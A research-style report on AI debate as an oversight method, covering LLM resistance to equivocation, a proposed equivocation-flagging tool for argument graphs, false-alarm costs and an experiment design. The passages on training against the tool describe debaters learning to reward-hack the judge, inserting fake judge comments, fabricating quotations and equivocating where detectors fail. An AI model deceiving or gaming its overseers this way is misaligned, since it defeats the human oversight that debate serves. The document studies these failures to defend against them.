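In other studies, models have to name the fallacy. This is harder because the model must tell the categories apart, but easier because every argument contains a mistake, so the model doesn't have to detect whether there is one. In Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, an unaided GPT-4 chose the correct category out of 13 for 40% of the arguments in LOGIC, a dataset of examples from educational websites.

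*Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, June 2026) reports better results on LOGIC when models are given a list of typical patterns for each fallacy. When the models had to match each argument to a pattern, GPT-4o named the right category 73.5% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 65.2%, but GPT-4.1-mini identified none of the equivocations. Across the models, scores were about 22% lower on the five categories that depend mainly on meaning or context, including equivocation, than on categories with a clearer structure, such as circular reasoning. The test set had only 299 arguments in 13 categories, so the result for any one category rests on few examples.

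Argument patterns are a poor guide to equivocation because an argument that equivocates can still have a good form. One way to extract an argument's structure is to replace its content words with placeholders. If A stands for "the end of life", the argument about death becomes "A is death, happiness is A, so happiness is death". This looks valid because A replaces both uses of "end", which hides the change in sense that the model is supposed to find.

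A tool for debates doesn't need to name the fallacy, only to report that "end" means ceasing in one node and purpose in another. A model might report this shift without labeling it "equivocation", or define equivocation correctly and still miss a real case. Low scores for naming the fallacy are therefore only indirect evidence of how well models detect it.

### Resisting an equivocation

A judge also has to avoid being persuaded. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, published in June, tested this with a benchmark called LoFa, short for "logical fallacy". It contains 1,952 factual questions and ten kinds of fallacious argument for a wrong answer to each. The test has three stages:

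1. The model answers a question. The test continues only if the answer is right.
2. The researchers state the false claim without any supporting argument. If the model accepts it, the test ends.
3. The model reads up to three arguments for the false claim, all using the same kind of fallacy, and answers the original question again after each one.

The first two stages screen out cases where the model didn't know the answer or would have believed the claim anyway. The score, LFR@3, is the share of the remaining cases that the model withstands:

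LFR@3 = (cases without a wrong answer after three arguments) ÷ (cases that passed the first two stages)

An answer of "don't know" counts as withstanding the arguments, so the score doesn't show how often the model still gave the right answer. The table gives averages over LoFa's four sets of questions and the result for equivocation on one of them, NQ1. The averages for all ten fallacies are calculated from the scores for each set.

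| Model | Equivocation, four sets | All ten fallacies, four sets | Equivocation, NQ1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4% | 62% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.3% | 70% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.4% | 77% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.6% | 66% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 84% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.8% | 89% | 92.2% |

Equivocation was the most effective fallacy against all three Llama models, and the 70B model resisted it less well than the 8B model. The 70B model, the largest of the three, withstood circular reasoning 93% of the time, so it wasn't simply giving in to repeated pressure. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 did far better against equivocation and were more vulnerable to appeals to authority. DeepSeek-V3 withstood equivocation 92.2% of the time on NQ1, but only 65.5% of the time on questions with yes-or-no answers.

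The newest of the six models, DeepSeek-V3, dates from December 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of how current models would do. They do show that models with similar overall resistance can differ greatly on equivocation, so a developer choosing a judge would need to test for it separately.

The scores also depend on which model writes the arguments. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote them and checked that each contained the intended fallacy. In a trial of this check, its labels matched those of five human experts more than 95% of the time. When GPT-4 wrote the NQ1 arguments instead, GPT-4's resistance to equivocation rose from 65.3% to 79.4%, while DeepSeek-V3's hardly changed. A debater trained to win might write more persuasive arguments than either DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4.

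The change of meaning is also obvious in many of LoFa's published examples. One is an argument that silicon, not oxygen, is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust, with an explicit proposal to redefine "abundance" as structural necessity. A skilled debater would change the meaning without announcing it. LoFa therefore tests whether a model will accept a new meaning more than whether it will notice one.

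In one conversation, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered that Qatar hosted the 2022 World Cup, and was then given three arguments for Brazil. The first was that Brazil had hosted it "spiritually", through its fans and football culture. The model replied that a host is the country that organises the event and provides the stadiums, which is the sense the question required. The second was based on the number of Brazilian players, and the model suggested that Brazil might be the "cultural host" but still answered Qatar. After the third, which cited a Brazilian network's broadcasting rights, the model wrote "You're a master of semantic pivots!" and changed its answer to Brazil.

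Asking a model to reason step by step may help. On NQ1, this raised GPT-4's resistance to most kinds of fallacy by 7 to 13 percentage points. But Llama 3.1 70B had already explained what "host" meant and noticed that the meaning was changing, so a warning about the shift would have given it no new information. It needed to keep applying the original meaning when it answered the question again.

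## How a flagging tool for argument graphs would work and be tested

A non-exhaustive search found no published tool that flags equivocation in the argument graph of an AI debate, and no test of one. The closest work is the LoFa benchmark of Shen and colleagues, which measures whether a model is persuaded by equivocation, not whether it can warn someone else about it. Most of the parts for such a tool exist separately. This section proposes a design that combines them, which nobody has tested as a whole.

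### From graph to flag

The tool would apply the single-reading test by checking whether one reading of a term makes both the premises and the inference of an argument acceptable.

1. Find each term that appears in two or more nodes on the same line of support, meaning a claim, the premises under it and whatever supports those premises.
2. List the readings the term could have in those nodes, and write each one out as a disambiguation.
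3. Take one reading at a time and substitute it for the term in every node on the line.
4. Check whether each rewritten premise is acceptable and whether the conclusion still follows.
5. Flag the term if no reading passes every check, although each premise and the inference passes on at least one reading.

Debates under the OpenAI rules are already close to graphs, because debaters write each claim with its sub-claims. For other debates, *GroundWork* (2026) provides a suitable format. The format specifies in advance which kinds of link may join which kinds of node, and it records where each component came from, so a flag could quote the debater's exact words. One kind of link joins nodes with a similar meaning or pattern of inference, which would help the first step when a debater writes "the iceberg" in one node and "the floating mass" in another.

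The tool also needs to skip unrelated pairs of nodes. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) includes a prompt for having a model pick out related pairs of propositions and rate each pair's consistency from 0 to 10, ignoring whether either proposition is true. The two steps of an equivocation look consistent in the original text, so they would probably get a high rating. The ratings would be more useful after the third step, when a reading that suits one node may clash with another node.

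### The primes argument, one reading at a time

In the worked example of Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debate narrows to the supporting claim that there are five primes up to 10, which rests on the premises that three are "between 0 and 5" and two are "between 5 and 10". "Between" can be read in four ways, depending on which endpoints are included.

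| Endpoints that count | "Three between 0 and 5" | "Two between 5 and 10" | Do the two counts add up to the primes up to 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | True (2, 3, 5) | True (5, 7) | No, 5 counts twice |
| Upper only | True (2, 3, 5) | False (7) | Yes |
| Lower only | False (2, 3) | True (5, 7) | Yes, because 10 is not prime |
| Neither | False (2, 3) | False (7) | No, 5 counts in neither |

No row passes all three checks, but every column has a pass somewhere, so the tool flags "between".

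An honest debater could argue that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and one between 5 and 10, which makes four. The argument passes every check if "between" includes only the upper endpoint, so the tool doesn't flag it, even though the word is just as ambiguous as before. An ambiguity detector would flag both arguments. A debater who claimed there are three primes between 5 and 10 would be wrong on every reading, and the opponent can attack an ordinary false claim like that without help.

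When a debater gives up a claim, every claim that relied on it loses support. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a verifier for conversations that could identify the affected claims. For example, if a debater gave up the claim that there are five primes up to 10, it could identify the claim that there are nine primes up to 20 as having lost support. The verifier records who has publicly committed to what and which premises each claim rests on. It also distinguishes separate assertions of the same proposition, which is useful because an equivocator may assert one sentence twice and mean different things by it.

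The primes example is easy because a program can do all the checking by counting. In the iceberg debate, substitution produces two premises: that more ice is now below the waterline, and that more ice and trapped air together are below it. Checking them requires knowing that the first is true and the second is false. If the tool can't determine this, it can still report that the conclusion about spilled water needs the second reading, and leave the opponent to dispute that premise.

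Listing the readings is likely to be the hardest step, as it was in the clarification experiments of Hou and colleagues. The number of combinations also grows quickly, reaching 1,024 for five terms with four readings each. The tool would therefore have to vary one term at a time, and it might miss an argument that depends on two terms changing meaning at once.

Substituting one reading everywhere can also be too strict. Suppose a debater argues that a study took three years and is forty pages long, so three years of work went into forty pages. No single reading of "study" makes both premises true, but the argument is fine. A reader of the OpenAI write-up raised a similar case, where *x* is 4 in one place and 2 in another because someone has squared it. Before raising a flag, the tool should therefore write out the reading that suits each premise, even if the readings differ, and test whether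 the conclusion follows. The conclusion about the study does follow, so the tool raises no flag. It still flags the primes argument, because any pair of readings that makes both premises true counts 5 twice.

### Exact checks first

A language model could make mistakes at any of these steps, so an ordinary program should do whatever parts it can do exactly. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, measured the difference in October. They took 112 short texts that people had annotated as argument graphs and inserted one defect at a time, such as a link to a node that didn't exist. Gemini 3.7 Flash then reviewed 404 damaged graphs and the 112 originals, three times each. In the table's detection rates, a defect counts as found if the model objected in at least one of the three runs.

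| | Language model | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Found a missing field | 96% | 100% |
| Found a duplicate identifier | 100% | 100% |
| Found a broken link | 100% | 100% |
| Found circular support | 97% | 100% |
| Objected to a correct graph | 11 of 112 | None |
| Changed its verdict on an identical correct graph | 6.2% | Never |
| Median time | 2.8 seconds | About 1 millisecond |

The model missed very little, but it objected to almost one in ten correct graphs. It made this mistake more often when a graph contained an exception (a premise that blocks an argument), because it sometimes treated the exception as support. Bąba and Chudziak conclude that a program should check every graph first, and a logic solver should then check the graphs that pass. Language models should review only what these exact methods can't decide. Debate between models should follow only when there is uncertainty, and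 human judgment should be the last resort.

These graphs had only three to ten nodes, and the researchers haven't yet built the solver stage. None of the inserted defects was a change of meaning, so the high recall is little evidence that the model can detect equivocation. The false objections are more worrying, because a model that wrongly objects to the structure of correct graphs is unlikely to make fewer false objections about meaning.

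When the model in the same study generated graphs itself, it never broke the rules for fields with a fixed list of allowed values. But the field for the type of reasoning accepted any text, and in 27 arguments the model entered something that was not a recognised type. Neither the program nor the reviewer could catch this, because nobody had specified what was allowed. Bąba and Chudziak conclude that someone has to declare a property before anything can check it. A flagging tool should therefore give each important term a field for its reading and allow only the readings listed in the second step. Filling in the field takes judgment, but a program can then compare the readings in linked nodes exactly.

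Once each reading has its own symbol, a solver could also check the arguments for each claim. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) describes a checker that gives every claim one of four labels. A claim is justified if at least one complete argument for it survives the objections, and defeated if complete arguments exist but all of them fail. It is contested if no argument is accepted and some remain undecided, and a gap if it has no complete argument at all. If "displacement of the ice" and "total displacement" are separate symbols, evidence about the first can't support a conclusion that depends on the second, so the checker would label the claim about spilled water a gap.

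If the model that fills in the graph gives both uses of "the iceberg" the same symbol, every exact check will pass and the tool will miss the ambiguity. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) describes a related failure in tasks such as scheduling, where requirements accumulate over several turns. A model's record of the requirements can remain consistent while its answer violates them, so a solver that checks only the record will not detect the violation.

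### When the graph is hidden

If the tool receives only a transcript, it must first rebuild the graph. Sanayei and colleagues tested this in September 2025 by asking models to list the links between arguments as well as rank the arguments. A link counted as correct only if the model identified both arguments it connected and correctly labeled it as support or attack.

With the best prompt for each set, the average F1 score was 0.71 on the Debatepedia debates and 0.59 on *Twelve Angry Men*. In the longest act, with 39 arguments, the models found 56% of the links, and 55% of the links they listed were correct. The tool can detect an equivocation between two premises of the same claim only if it has found the links from both premises to that claim. If errors are independent, it would find both about 31% of the time.

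The models also depended on the order of the speeches. When the researchers shuffled the arguments without changing the links, the rank correlation for Llama 3 70B fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on Debatepedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. Recursive debates pose the same difficulty because they can return to an early claim several rounds later. Newer models would probably recover more of the graph, but making debaters state their links as they argue is simpler and safer.

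### What false alarms cost

Even with a complete graph, most flags could be wrong. Suppose a debate has ten important terms and each appears in six nodes. That gives 15 pairs per term, or 150 pairs to compare. Suppose also that only one pair contains a real shift and the tool catches 90% of real shifts.

| False-alarm rate | Expected false flags | Expected correct flags | Share of flags that are right |
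|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.9 | 0.9 | 6% |
| 1% | 1.5 | 0.9 | 38% |
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.9 | 86% |

Perfect recall would barely improve the first row. The older models that compared word senses without a list of meanings raised false alarms on about a third of harmless pairs. At that rate, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct.

Merging the flags for each term into one warning gives the judge less to read, but many of the warnings would still be wrong. Each harmless term has 15 pairs that could set off a false alarm. If the tool wrongly flags 10% of these pairs, and its errors are independent, about seven of the nine harmless terms would get a warning, compared with about one if the rate is 1%.

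A second check on the flagged pairs would help more. If it also caught 90% of real shifts and wrongly flagged only 10% of harmless pairs, the share of correct flags would rise from 6% to 35%. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both are language models but more plausible if one is a model and the other is a program or a solver.

### A note, a question or a penalty

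The damage from a false flag also depends on what the flag does.

| Use of the flag | If the flag is wrong | If the debater is equivocating |
|---|---|---|
| Note to the judge | The judge reads two extra sentences and may start to distrust an honest debater | The judge sees both readings but must work out why they matter |
| Question to the debater | The debater spends time on an answer | The debater has to choose a reading, and the opponent can use the answer |
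| Penalty | An honest debater loses points | The debater loses points even if the judge doesn't understand the trick |

A penalty wouldn't depend on the judge, but it would need a far better detector. With a 10% false-alarm rate in the example above, about 16 of every 17 penalties would be for harmless text. Penalties would also encourage debaters to complain about ambiguity. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of maths problems, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. These objections rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but they sometimes earned the critic a little reward because it was rewarded for its share of the votes. A penalty for ambiguity would increase that reward.

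*Elenchus* (Allen, March 2026) gives a model for using flags as questions. A person commits to claims about a subject, and a language model proposes "tensions", meaning sets of claims and denials that may be inconsistent. The person can retract a claim, refine it, or contest the tension. Only the tensions the person accepts enter the final record. Allen argues that a false alarm therefore wastes one turn. A missed tension is more serious because people may never notice it.

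The published trial was a single session with one expert, a co-editor of a family of web standards for recording where data came from. The model read a 350-word section of one standard, extracted ten commitments and raised seven challenges. One challenge was about whether an activity can be instantaneous, and the expert settled it by distinguishing activities, which take time, from events, which don't. Six of the seven challenges matched issues in a separate history of the standard's design, and the expert retracted one claim. However, every challenge led the expert to accept at least one new implication, so the session didn't show how well people reject bad challenges. Allen acknowledges that it also didn't test whether the model could find problems that were new to the expert.

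Elenchus can let the person answering decide whether a flag stands, because that person is trying to develop a coherent position. A dishonest debater is trying to win and would contest every correct flag. In a debate, contesting a flag should therefore add the debater's reason to the record but leave the flag in place. Putting the question a flag raises to an earlier copy of the debater, as in cross-examination, would be safer still.

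Refining a claim is easier to adapt to debate. The debater replaces "the iceberg" with "the ice" or "the ice and its trapped air", and the tool makes the same change everywhere. The OpenAI rules let debaters give a passage a short label and reuse it, and the judge could trust that the label stood for exactly that text. A label for a reading would save space in the same way. Debaters could refine claims even under rules that forbid them to concede their assigned statement, like those in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, because making a term precise is not a concession.

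The best use for an imperfect detector is therefore to prompt questions. Sixteen questions and their answers would take up to 6,400 characters, at the OpenAI limit of 200 characters for each question and each answer. The judge would have to read them only if an answer was inconsistent or evasive.

### Debaters trained to get past the tool

A tool that works on today's debates might stop working once debaters train against it. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. In their main experiments, limiting critiques to 150 words was enough to prevent this, but instructions were not. A critic told to confirm correct solutions ended up nitpicking in the same way as one told to attack, because both had the same reward.

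Some of the tricks in those experiments would also work against a flagging tool. When the model trained without an opponent, it learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. A debater could write a fake notice saying that no equivocation had been found, so the tool's messages should reach the judge through a channel that debaters can't write to. Critics facing a weakened judge routinely made up quotations from the other side, which a program can catch by searching the transcript for the quoted words.

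Other tricks would target the detector. A debater could avoid repeating a term by switching to a pronoun or synonym when the term's meaning changes. It could also fill its argument with harmless ambiguities, so that the judge misses the one flag that matters among twenty others.

Length limits make some of this harder, but they also constrain honest debaters. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their word limits can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. The honest debaters at OpenAI had this problem when they tried to contrast two uses of "the iceberg" in 250 characters. A flag that set the two passages side by side would show the contrast without using any of their characters.

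Blind spots that the debater and the detector share are harder to deal with. Ejaz and colleagues found 69 false definitions that every model they tested accepted, including models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so using a detector from a different company than the debater would help only partly. Training rewards whatever succeeds, so a debater could learn to equivocate only where the detector fails, without anyone intending it. This could happen even if such gaps might look negligible in a random sample of arguments. To catch this, developers could keep a second detector out of training and have people examine a sample of debates that neither detector flagged.

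### An experiment to find out whether flags help

The experiment should measure whether judges reach the right answer more often with flags than without them, because a detector could have high recall without helping the judge. In one LoFa conversation, Llama 3.1 70B pointed out the shifts in meaning but then accepted them.

The harmless arguments in the test need as much care as the equivocations. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) sampled 183 valid examples from four existing benchmarks and found only three that used the same pattern of reasoning as a common fallacy without committing it. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write hundreds more of this kind. In their example, a fallacious argument about the climate cites a talk-show host, and its valid counterpart cites a climatologist. Human annotators judged 67 of a sample of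 72 generated arguments to be valid.

| Detector | False alarms on the benchmark's own valid examples | False alarms on the matched valid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on the benchmark | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

The trained classifier had mostly learned to recognise the pattern rather than the mistake. The language models' results depended on the prompt. When Singh and colleagues asked only whether an argument was fallacious, both Claude models raised fewer false alarms on the matched arguments than on the benchmark's own arguments. The study's eight fallacies did not include equivocation, but a test for it could go wrong in the same way. If only the dishonest arguments repeat an ambiguous word, a detector can score well by finding ambiguous words.

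Each question in the experiment should therefore come with four arguments on the same topic and of similar length.

| Argument | How it uses the ambiguous term | Conclusion | Should the tool flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted shift | The reading changes, and the argument depends on the change | False | Yes |
| Honest control | One reading throughout | True | No |
| Harmless shift | The reading changes, but the inference is still good | True | No |
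| Plain error | One reading throughout, with a false premise | False | No |

Researchers could adapt the LoFa method, in which a model writes arguments and tries again when one fails a check. But LoFa gave the writing model invented facts along with real ones from Wikipedia, so a tested model that changed its answer may have accepted an invented fact rather than missed a shift in meaning. In the new test, every premise in an argument with a planted shift should be true on at least one reading. People who know the subject should confirm this by filling in a table like the one for "between". They should also write some of the arguments themselves, in case models can't produce the kinds of shifts they fail to detect.

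Judges would then see the debates under one of four conditions:

- no flags
- the tool's flags
- the same number of flags on randomly chosen pairs of nodes
- perfect flags, taken from the answer key

The random flags show whether judges improve merely because a warning makes them read more carefully. The perfect flags show the most any detector could achieve. If perfect flags don't help, a better detector won't help either, and researchers should work on the judge or the rules of the debate. If perfect flags help but the tool's flags don't, the detector is the problem. The same design can be used to compare the effects of notes, questions and penalties.

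The judges should range from weak to strong, because flags could help weak judges but hinder stronger ones. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a cooperative alternative to debate improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but lowered those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a flag from a tool weaker than the judge might only distract. The experiment should also include human judges, since debate has affected human and model judges differently.

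At the usual 5% significance level, a test of the tool would need about 360 debates in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in judges' accuracy on planted shifts from 60% to 70%. Models could easily judge that many, while people taking ten minutes per debate would need 60 hours per condition.

Accuracy on the other three kinds of argument matters just as much. Suppose flags raise accuracy from 60% to 75% on debates with a shift, but lower it from 90% to 87% on the rest. If one debate in five contains a shift, overall accuracy rises only from 84% to 84.6%. If half of them do, it rises from 75% to 81%. Training debaters against the tool could raise or lower the share of debates with shifts, depending on whether equivocation still wins. The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment on debaters trained this way, using new questions and the second detector, which took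 no part in the training.
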